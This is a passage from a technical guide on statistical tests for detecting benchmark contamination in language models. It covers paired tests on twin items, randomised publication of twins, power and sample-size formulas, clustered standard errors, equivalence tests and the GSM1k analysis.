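If items carry partial credit, each pair has a difference d, the public score minus the private score, which can be any number from −1 to 1. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

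t = d̄ / ( s / √n )

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. In the earlier partial-credit example, if the twins' scores have a correlation of 0.5, s is 0.31, the standard error is 1.4 points and t is 5.8, against 4.1 for the unpaired test. On right-or-wrong items, the t-test and McNemar's test nearly agree: for 90 against 50, t is 3.42 and z is 3.38.

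*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for pass rates averaged over repeated answers. It paired each problem's pass rate under a clean model with the rate under a contaminated one. The paper chose this test because the rates clustered near 0% and 100%, so most differences were tiny and a few were huge, which is far from a normal distribution. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Mitra also recommends it for non-normal scores.

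There is a case against using the Wilcoxon test for a public-private gap. The gap is a difference between averages, but the test uses ranks, so it can give a significant result when the average gap is close to zero, or miss a gap that a few large differences produce. The t-test needs the average difference to be roughly normal, which it usually is with several hundred twins, even if the individual differences are not.

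With fewer twins, a sign-flip test still tests the average difference without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The analyst repeatedly flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, as if swapping the twins' labels, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *evalci* tries every combination of signs for 12 or fewer pairs and samples combinations at random for more. On right-or-wrong items, the sign-flip test is the exact McNemar test.

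To get a bootstrap confidence interval for the gap, the analyst draws 500 pairs with replacement from the original 500, calculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting gaps are the ends of the 95% interval. Each draw must keep twins together, because drawing public and private items separately would give the wider unpaired interval.

As with unrelated splits, the analyst should average repeated answers before testing, so that each pair gives one difference. Counting three attempts at each twin as separate pairs can make z up to √3 times too large, so a z of 3.4 could become 5.9. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that runs each test scenario with three random seeds, makes the same argument for comparisons between two systems. If one system wins a scenario on all three seeds, a pooled McNemar test counts three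 wins, although the three runs share the same hidden requirements and the same faulty code. The benchmark's main test instead gives the scenario a single difference of three and flips the sign of that whole difference.

### PaCoST and tests on confidence

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, applied a paired t-test to twins in an early attempt to detect benchmark contamination. Their method does not compare right and wrong answers. It has four steps:

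1. A language model, Llama-2-Chat-7B, rephrases each benchmark question without changing the correct answer.
2. The model under test answers both versions.
3. It then judges whether each of its answers is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence.
4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the original questions.

To check the method on models with known exposure, the researchers first trained Llama and Mistral models on 1,000 questions from a newly released dataset. The test gave p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 unseen questions from the same dataset. Before this training, neither model gave a significant result.

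Zhang and colleagues then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks, with 400 questions from each. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Nine of the ten models had at least two significant results. They concluded that almost all the models and benchmarks were suspect to some degree.

A model can be more confident about a question without being more likely to answer it correctly. *CleanScore* ran a similar confidence test, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own text, alongside its accuracy audit of five models on two benchmarks. The two methods disagreed only for Phi-3-mini on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Phi-3-mini was significantly more confident on the public wording (p = 0.017), but it solved 59.5% of the public questions and 59.8% of the rewritten ones. It may have recognised the wording without this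 affecting its answers, or the confidence result may be due to chance, since it is not significant after correction for ten tests. Either way, the public score, which leaderboards use to rank models, was not inflated.

PaCoST also requires a model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A test on accuracy needs only the answers.

### Whether twins are equally hard

Every test in this section assumes that the twins would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. A rewrite can easily break that assumption by being clearer than the original or by losing a detail. Two people checked samples of the PaCoST rephrasings and rejected about 10% of them for changing the meaning of the question or merely copying it.

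A twin's wording can affect the comparison even when its meaning is unchanged. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) point out in *STAMP Your Content* that language models tend to prefer text written by language models. PaCoST compares human questions with machine rephrasings, so its twins differ in authorship as well as exposure. On four of five benchmarks, a simple classifier that only counted words could tell the human versions from the machine ones fairly well.

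The PaCoST results hint at this. Zhang and colleagues ran their test on the original, uncontaminated Llama model with five random seeds and two sets of questions. If the twins were exchangeable, p-values from separate datasets would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all ten of those runs gave p-values between 0.73 and 0.99. In a one-sided test, p-values that high suggest that the model was usually more confident on the rephrased questions. The ten runs used the same dataset, so they are not independent evidence. But for this model, the bias would tend to make the test miss exposure rather than falsely detect it.

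The bias can also go the other way. *CleanScore* cites a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, than on paraphrases of them. Much smaller differences also matter. In CleanScore's simulations without contamination, its randomization test gave false alarms 11% of the time when the fresh versions were 2 points harder and 32% when they were 5 points harder. With one fresh version per item, that test is the exact McNemar test.

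Some altered twins are harder by design. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark of competition problems and had mathematically trained PhD students write two new versions of each. The simple version can be solved by the original method, and the hard version cannot, although the wording barely changes. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 263 of the originals, 265 of the simple versions and 219 of the hard ones. Whichever problems it missed, McNemar's test on the originals and the hard versions gives a z of at least 5. A test on twins like these would say almost nothing about exposure, because the gap would be there anyway. (Some of the errors do come from memory: by the paper's estimate from 20 cases, 40% of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions came from applying what it had memorised about the original.)

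The simple versions are more useful because the original MATH problems came from both the benchmark's training split, which developers are allowed to train on, and its test split, which they are not. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the training-split originals and 7% of their simple versions. On the test split, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions. If the simple versions were just harder, its score should have fallen on both splits, so the fall on the training split alone is good evidence of exposure.

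Private twins can also be too similar to the public items to reveal contamination. *CleanScore* deliberately trained four small models on the public wording of 100 maths problems. Relative to untouched problems, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen, so a test on these twins would find a gap of only 6 points. On ARC-Challenge, where the rewrites kept the answer options word for word, training on the questions and answers raised accuracy by 49 points on the public version and 51 on the rewritten one, so comparing the two would not reveal the exposure. By contrast, *Hubble* (2025), a set of models with test items planted in their training data, found that the models did not generalise from a planted item to its minimal pair, a near-copy with a small change.

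A private twin that keeps the public item's answer lets a model reuse what it memorised, so the gap understates exposure. Changing the numbers and the answer prevents this, but makes the two items more likely to differ in difficulty.

### Publishing one twin at random

The owner can keep differences in difficulty between twins from biasing the test by writing both twins first and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which one to publish. An unexposed model would give the same answers whichever twin was published, so only the coin decides whether a discordant pair favors the public or the private side. The binomial distribution in McNemar's test is then exact, even if one twin in every pair is much harder than the other.

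Unequal twins no longer cause false positives, but they still produce more discordant pairs, which increases the standard error and makes a real gap harder to detect.

The benchmark owner needs to toss a coin separately for each pair to decide which version to publish. If one person writes all the "A" versions and another writes all the "B" versions, and a single toss publishes every A, the accuracy gap will include any difference between the two writers' items.

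Rastogi and colleagues use a version of this design. A language model writes several rephrasings of every item, each with a different watermark. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that depends on a secret key. They publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private. All the versions come from the same process, so the word-counting classifier could not tell them apart. To test a model, they measure how predictable the published text is to it compared with the average of the private versions, and run a one-sided paired t-test on the differences.

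They checked their test by training a small model, Pythia 1B, on a further 6.7 billion tokens (word fragments) that included four benchmarks, with each item appearing once. The test detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while PaCoST detected one. Without pairing, their test also detected only one, so most of its power came from comparing each item with its own twins.

Their design picks one key for a whole benchmark instead of choosing one at random for each item, so it assumes that no key is inherently easier to predict. They checked this with new items that carried the published key but had not been in the training data. The p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, so the test gave no false positives. Like PaCoST, it measures familiarity with the text, not whether the score is inflated. To test for inflation, the owner would need to run McNemar's test on the answers to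 the same random twins.

Once a benchmark is public, its owner can no longer toss a coin to choose which version of each item to publish. As a partial substitute, *CleanScore* wrote control items that had never been public, each with an "original" and fresh rewrites, and measured the accuracy gap between them. No model could have seen these items, so their gap estimates the effect of rewriting alone, and the auditor can subtract it from the benchmark's gap. This correction greatly reduced power in simulated audits of 200 maths items with 60 control items. The uncorrected interval detected a planted 10-point advantage 96% of the time, while a rule that also required the corrected interval to exclude zero detected it 5% of the time. The correction assumes that rewriting affects new control items and old benchmark items about equally.

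*Excess Separability* (2026) advises benchmark makers to set aside a random share of the items while building the benchmark and publish it as a matched twin at release. It cites GSM1k, a set of new problems that researchers wrote to match GSM8K years after GSM8K's release, as an example of how useful a twin is and how much work it takes to make one late.

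## How many items a test needs

Even a correct test can miss a real gap if there are too few items. A test's power is the probability that it finds a true gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, and the smallest true gap the test can find with that power is the minimum detectable gap. Before running the model, an evaluator can calculate this gap from the split sizes and a rough guess at the accuracy.

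### The minimum detectable gap

In the running example, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed gap of 1.96 × 2.9, or about 5.7 points. If the true gap were exactly 5.7 points, chance would push the observed gap below that threshold half the time, and the test would miss it half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average only 20% of the time. Together the two distances make 2.80 standard errors:

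minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Public items | Private items | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 18.2 points |
| 500 | 500 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 615 | 205 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

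(MCP-Atlas has splits of 500 and 500, and GIM has splits of 615 and 205.)

Power drops quickly below the minimum detectable gap. With 500 items in each split, the test detects a true gap of 5 points about 41% of the time and one of 3 points about 18% of the time. When the test does detect the 3-point gap, the estimate is too large, because an observed gap must be at least 5.7 points to be significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an estimate that shrank in this way. In a small preliminary run, harmful training data appeared to lower a model's score on one behaviour by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that behaviour for further study because its shift was among the clearest, and with new questions the drop was 12 points.

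Solving the formula for n gives the number of items needed in each of two equal splits:

n = 2 × 2.80² × p(1 − p) / gap²

At 70% accuracy, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 330 items per split, a 5-point gap 1,320, a 2-point gap 8,240 and a 1-point gap 33,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed.

The other settings matter less. With 500 items per split, the minimum detectable gap is 8.9 points at 50% accuracy and 5.3 at 90%. Raising power from 80% to 90% multiplies the gap by 1.16. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses a multiplier of 2.49 instead of 2.80, which lowers a minimum detectable gap of 8.1 points to 7.2. Fisher's exact test is slightly less powerful than the z-test and needs about 25 more items per split to detect an 8-point gap.

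### When the model saw only some of the public items

If a model saw only some of the public items during training, the gap is smaller and takes more items to detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, consider a model that saw an unknown fraction of a benchmark's items. Its average score shifts by that fraction times the effect of seeing an item. If seeing an item raises accuracy on it by 30 points, a model that saw every public item has a 30-point gap, which takes roughly 40 items per split to detect. A model that saw a tenth of them has a 3-point gap, which takes about 3,700 items per split.

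The number for the 30-point gap is only a rough guide, since the normal approximation is poor for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used a similar formula to plan tests for memorised text, then ran the tests at the planned sizes. Those sizes were unreliable in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. A planner that simulated the actual test worked better, though it tended to overestimate the number of items needed. To simulate a test of a public-private gap, the evaluator picks an accuracy for each split, generates a few thousand sets of fake results, runs the planned test on each set and counts how many results are significant.

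### The smaller split sets the limit

Adding public items reduces 1/n₁ in the formula but leaves 1/n₂ unchanged. With 205 private items and 70% accuracy, the minimum detectable gap is 12.7 points with 205 public items, 10.4 with 615 and 9.4 with 2,050. Even with unlimited public items, it would be 9.0. Doubling the private items to 410 while keeping 615 public ones lowers it to 8.2, a larger reduction than any number of extra public items could give.

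Shihab and colleagues combine two sample sizes into one effective size, 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which is always smaller than either sample. For 615 and 205 items, the effective size is about 154. An even split of the same 820 items would raise it to 205, and the minimum detectable gap would be 9.0 points.

A small public split has the same effect. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, so the minimum detectable gap at 70% accuracy would be at least about 37 points, however many private problems there were.

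### Twin items

For twins, the standard error depends on the share of discordant pairs, d, and the number of pairs, n:

minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.80 × √( d / n )

(This leaves out the square of the gap, which is usually small.) In the twin version of the running example, 140 of the 500 pairs were discordant, so d is 28% and the minimum detectable gap is 6.6 points instead of 8.1. Closer twins do better:

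| Share of discordant pairs | Minimum detectable gap with 500 pairs | Pairs needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 160 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 380 |
| 28% | 6.6 | 880 |
| 42% | 8.1 | 1,320 |

At 70% accuracy, the expected share of discordant pairs is 42% if the results on the two twins are independent. The first row is optimistic because 160 pairs would contain only about eight discordant ones, and the exact McNemar test needs at least six to reach significance. A benchmark owner can estimate d during planning by running a few models on a pilot set of twins.

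The same formula applies when two models answer the same items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used it on 40 comparisons, every pairing of five open models on four benchmarks. The unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. This ratio is about 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two sets of results, so a ratio of 2.15 implies a correlation of about 0.53. The twins in the running example have a correlation of 0.34, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

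Kotawala also checked whether the formula gives the intended power by drawing 1,000 random samples of the recommended size for three of the model pairs and running McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. In separate simulations designed for 80% power, the exact McNemar test had a median power of 76% and the mid-p version 79%, so the exact test needs slightly more paired observations.

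The variance of a gap comes from both scores, so the sample-size formula must include both variances. Starting from a formula with only one score's variance and multiplying the result by 1 − r gives about half the right number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, Kotawala shows that this shortcut gives 515 pairs and the correct formula gives 1,028.

The gap in these formulas should be the smallest one that would matter to the evaluator, chosen in advance. Some analysts instead calculate power from the gap they observed, which adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, an observed gap with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has a calculated power of about 50%. Kotawala uses observed gaps for a different purpose, to estimate how large a benchmark would have to be to detect gaps of that size reliably. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 had too few items for 80% power, including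 all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. All 23 comparisons with gaps above 5 points had enough items.

### Repeated answers

A model's accuracy varies for two reasons: the benchmark contains one set of items rather than another, and the model may answer the same item differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* separates the two. Let x be the probability that the model solves a particular item, so that x varies from item to item. If the model answers each of n items K times and the evaluator averages the answers, then:

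variance of the accuracy = ( Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K ) / n

Var(x) is the item noise, the variation due to which items the benchmark contains. The average of x(1 − x) is the answer noise, the only one of the two that shrinks as K grows.

The paper's example has items of every difficulty in equal proportion, so x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item noise is then 1/12 and the answer noise 1/6. Together they equal 1/4, which is p(1 − p) at 50% accuracy. With K answers per item, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its size with one answer. Two answers per item cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

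With 500 public and 500 private items, this gives the following minimum detectable gaps. The last column shows what an evaluator would wrongly calculate by counting every answer as a separate item:

| Answers per item | Correct | Counting answers as items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.1 | 0 |

The last column is wrong because a second answer to an item is no evidence about any other item. If a model always solves certain items and always misses the rest, its ten answers to an item are all right or all wrong, so nine of them add no information. In the example with ten answers per item, treating the 5,000 answers in each split as independent makes the standard error half its correct size. A test at the 5% level would then give a false alarm about 33% of the time.

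Collecting four answers to each item reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of items, but takes twice as much computing time. Adding items is therefore better if more are available, but new private items are expensive to write, while extra answers need only computing time.

Averaging helps most when the comparison is also paired, which cancels the item noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, an unpaired comparison of two models at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, needs a difference of about 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times larger than these thresholds. Unrelated public and private items cannot be paired, so averaging brings only the smaller improvement, from about 11 points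 to about 8 in this example.

If the model is equally likely to solve both items in each twin pair, the item noise cancels completely. In the even-difficulty example, 500 such pairs have a minimum detectable gap of 7.2 points with one answer per item and 2.3 points with ten. Real twins differ a little, so some item noise remains.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against running the model at temperature 0 to remove answer noise. On a true-or-false question, the model would always give its more likely answer, so an item it solves 60% of the time becomes one it always solves, and a 40% item becomes one it always misses. In the paper's example, this triples the item noise from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more answers per item can't reduce it. For multiple-choice items that the model answers without reasoning first, the paper recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct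 option as the score, which has the same effect as averaging unlimited answers.

### When a gap is not significant

If the running example had only 100 items in each split, with the same scores of 74% and 66%, the p-value would be about 0.22 and the 95% interval would run from −5 to 21 points. Concluding that the model has no gap would be a mistake, because the data are compatible with a gap of 20 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

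No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a stated margin. The procedure, known as two one-sided tests, has three steps:

1. Before seeing the scores, choose a margin m, the largest gap that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true gap of +m or more, using z = (gap − m) / SE, and a true gap of −m or less, using z = (gap + m) / SE.
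3. Conclude that the accuracies are equivalent within the margin only if both tests are significant at the 5% level, meaning that the first z is below −1.645 and the second is above 1.645.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level.

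An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out. With a margin of 3 points and accuracies around 70%, they look like this:

| Items per split | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 points | −4.8 to 6.4 | −3.9 to 5.5 | Undetermined |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 | −0.7 to 2.3 | Equivalent |
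| 500 | 8.0 | 2.3 to 13.7 | 3.3 to 12.7 | Different |
| 250,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |

The gap is the same in the first two rows and is not significant in either, but only the larger benchmark supports a claim that the gap is negligible.

Showing that two splits are equivalent takes slightly more items than detecting a gap between them. For 80% power when the true gap is zero, the equivalence margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors, so the smallest usable margin with 500 items per split is about 8.5 points. A 5-point margin takes about 1,440 items per split, and a 3-point margin takes about 4,000. If the true gap is 1 point rather than zero, the 3-point margin takes about 6,500, and the number grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

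For twins, the number of pairs is 2.93² × d / m². Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the same idea to claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, although they disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That number is too low, because Singh's formula multiplies the standard error by 2.49 instead of 2.93, so the test would have only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. Lakens's formula gives about 3,800.

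Singh also audited 16 published claims that compressed models matched their originals. None had stated a margin in advance.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how large a gap matters. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision, such as whether to develop a drug. For a benchmark, the margin might be the difference that would change which model a buyer chooses. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no such basis use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This works poorly for small benchmarks, because with 100 items per split, gaps of up to 18 points would count as negligible.

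*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, shows how much the result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages on 900 matched pairs of puzzles, by up to 4.8 points. All four still passed the equivalence test because the margin was 10 points, the tolerance already used for the benchmark's difficulty levels. With a margin of 3 points, a model with a 4.8-point difference would have failed.

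### When a significant gap is unimportant

With enough items, almost any gap becomes significant. Kaggle's Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge had 59,657 public test items and 139,199 private ones. At 55% accuracy, roughly that of the leading entries, the standard error of the gap is 0.24 points and the minimum detectable gap is 0.7 points. The leading entries were about a point more accurate on the public items than on the private ones. For a single entry, a 1-point gap on these splits has a p-value of about 0.00004, even though the two accuracies are almost the same.

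Whether a one-point gap matters depends on the use. It could change who wins a competition in which the top entries are less than a point apart, but it would hardly affect a decision whether to use the model at all. The p-value can't show whether the gap matters, because it depends on the number of items as well as the size of the gap.

With large splits, a test also detects small differences that have nothing to do with exposure. The choice of AI judge can change a score, as it did in MCP-Atlas. If an evaluator graded 250,000 public and 250,000 private items with different judges, a 0.4-point gap caused by the judges would usually be statistically significant.

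## When the i.i.d. assumption holds

Most of the tests and sample-size formulas above assume that the items are i.i.d. This is short for "independent and identically distributed" and means that each item is a separate draw from the same population. For a public-private gap, the assumption comes down to three conditions:

1. Items within a split are independent, so a model's result on one item gives no hint about its result on another.
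2. Both splits come from the same population, so a model that had seen neither would be equally accurate on both.
3. The private items have not influenced the model.

The textbook definition of i.i.d. covers only independence and a common population, but a private split is useless for comparison if the model has already learned from it.

Related items make the standard error too small, so gaps due to chance look significant. Splits from different populations produce a real gap unrelated to exposure. Leaked private items raise the private score, which narrows the gap and hides exposure. None of these problems can be detected from the p-value.

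### Related items

Many benchmarks contain clusters of items that share a source. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a multilingual benchmark may pose the same problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss several of its questions, so 15 related questions give less information than 15 unrelated ones.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions, five on each of four passages, and solves 12 of them (60%). At that accuracy it should solve three questions per passage:

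| Passage | Solved | Expected | Deviation | Deviation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

The ordinary standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11.0 points. The clustered standard error uses the deviation of each whole passage:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √( sum of the squared cluster deviations ) = √10 / 20 = 15.8 points

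*Adding Error Bars to Evals* writes the same quantity as the ordinary variance plus a term for every pair of items in the same cluster. The term is positive when the model does better than average on both items or worse on both, and negative otherwise. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error is correct. If a model always solves all of a cluster or none of it, each cluster counts as one observation. In the example the variance doubles, so the 20 questions are worth about 10 independent ones. (Four clusters are enough to show the arithmetic, but an estimate from so few is unreliable. The method needs dozens.)

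The same paper measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H consist of questions about passages, and MGSM includes each of its maths problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Inflation | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 times | 52% |
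| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 times | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 times | 7% |

The last column, calculated from the inflation, gives the probability that a gap would be significant under an ordinary z-test when the two splits have the same underlying accuracy and both have clusters like these.

For clusters of equal size m, clustering inflates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. MGSM has ten items per cluster, so a factor of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. RACE-H has about three questions per passage and a correlation of about 0.09.

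If the running example consisted of 100 clusters of ten items, with results within each cluster as correlated as in MGSM, the standard error of the 8-point gap would rise from 2.9 to 5.4 points. The p-value would be 0.14 instead of 0.006, and the 95% interval would run from −2.6 to 18.6 points. The required sample size scales with the square of the standard error, so detecting a 5-point gap at 70% accuracy would take about 4,700 items per split instead of 1,320.

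For two unrelated splits, the analyst calculates a clustered standard error for each and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. For twin items, the formula subtracts the average difference from each pair's difference in score and sums the results within each cluster. The GSM-Symbolic comparison in the section on twins needs this correction because some of its pairs were variants of the same problem.

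### Keeping clusters whole

A benchmark's owner should put each cluster entirely in one split. If a passage has questions in both splits, a model trained on the public ones may have learned facts that answer the private ones. This would raise its private score, so the gap would understate its exposure to the public questions.

Assigning whole clusters changes the random draw that the significance test has to imitate. Suppose the owner publishes passages A and B and keeps C and D private. The model solves 9 of 10 public questions and 3 of 10 private ones, the same scores as in the row-order example, where Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.020. Fisher's test treats all 184,756 ways of choosing 10 questions from 20 as equally likely. But the owner chose two passages out of four, which can happen in only six ways:

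| Public passages | Public solved | Private solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 3 | 60 points |
| A and C | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| A and D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B and D | 5 | 7 | −20 |
| C and D | 3 | 9 | −60 |

Two of the six draws give a gap of at least 60 points in either direction, so the correct p-value is 0.33. With equal numbers of clusters in each split, a two-sided test needs at least eight clusters to reach the 5% level, no matter how many questions each cluster contains.

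To compute a bootstrap interval for the gap, the analyst should draw whole passages with replacement, separately in each split, and keep all the questions from each passage drawn. Drawing individual questions would give an interval that is too narrow.

### One population or two

An owner who writes all the items first and then splits them at random satisfies the common-population condition by design. Strictly speaking, the items are then exchangeable rather than independent, because each one that goes into the public split is unavailable for the private one, but Fisher's test requires only exchangeability. The quality of the pool does not matter either, since a pool of badly written items gives two equally bad splits. Other methods of splitting give no such guarantee. (Some Kaggle competitions, for example, split their data by something other than chance.)

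*Excess Separability* proposes checking whether a classifier trained only on the items' text can tell the two sets apart. On WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia text from before and after a cutoff date, such a classifier was about 86% accurate without querying a language model. On a test file that researchers had divided at random, it was 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. Low accuracy is reassuring but doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard, because two sets can read alike and still differ in difficulty.

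*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* shows that a well-matched comparison set matters. Only 201 of its 335 tests for training exposure gave the right answer. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares suspect text with text the model has never seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when both came from the same corpus, and all four errors were missed detections. When the two sets differed in distribution, it could report exposure that had not happened.

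For the first ARC-AGI benchmark, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) treated a system as overfit if its scores on the 400 public evaluation tasks and the 100 semi-private ones differed by more than 10 points. At accuracies of 50 to 60%, the standard error of that gap is about 5.5 points, so this rule would flag about 7% of systems by chance even if the two sets were equally hard. One system scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap with a p-value of about 0.005. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but unequal difficulty plausibly could, since there are signs that the public tasks were easier.

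An evaluator can also break the common-population condition by running only some of the tasks. In the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, against 38.8% for systems tested on 100 or more. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different systems, but the survey includes biased task selection among its explanations for the gap.

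### GSM1k, a private set written later

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, and its public test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues set out to build a private equivalent, GSM1k, at a cost of about $180,000.

Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a specified number of solution steps, without help from language models. They were told not to reuse a setting, which helps keep the items independent. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

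The researchers made three checks that the two sets were equally hard:

- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Nineteen people looked at groups of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% by guessing.
- Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, had similar scores on both sets.

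These checks would have caught a large difference in difficulty but not a modest one. If the published spreads of 0.93 and 1.11 problems are standard deviations across the 14 people, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4. The data would then be consistent with people solving anywhere from 0.5 fewer to 1.0 more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. The odd-one-out result is 1.6 standard errors above guessing, and the attempts are clustered because each person made many of them. GPT-2 was too weak to be informative because its largest version solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k.

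The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Two models that both solved 66.0% of GSM8K show how the two-proportion z-test separates gaps of different sizes:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | z | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 points | 3.33 | 0.0009 | 2.6 to 10.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3.0 | 1.59 | 0.11 | −0.7 to 6.7 |

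With these numbers of items, the minimum detectable gap at 65% accuracy is about 5.3 points, so the test had little chance of detecting a true 3-point gap. The paper's results table labels its p-values two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test. For example, the p-value for Mixtral is 0.056, half the two-sided value. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly better on GSM8K and two did significantly better on GSM1k.

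Some gaps depended heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL solved 18.7% of GSM8K and did about 3 points better on GSM1k. With an alternative prompt, it solved 76.0% of GSM8K and did 6.4 points worse on GSM1k. Llama-3-8B's gap shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. Zhang and colleagues found that the same families of models generally looked overfit with either prompt.

The GSM1k paper cautions that GSM1k and GSM8K are "only highly similar, but not identically distributed". It also suggests that GSM1k may be slightly easier, since several Claude models did better on it, in which case the gaps understate exposure. Two years later, *Excess Separability* accepts that the gap is real and carefully measured, but argues that scores alone can't explain it. Besides memorisation, the possible causes are imperfect matching, GSM1k being harder in some way that wasn't matched, and overfitting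 to GSM8K's style. It suggests running a text-only classifier on GSM8K and GSM1k, but does not do so.

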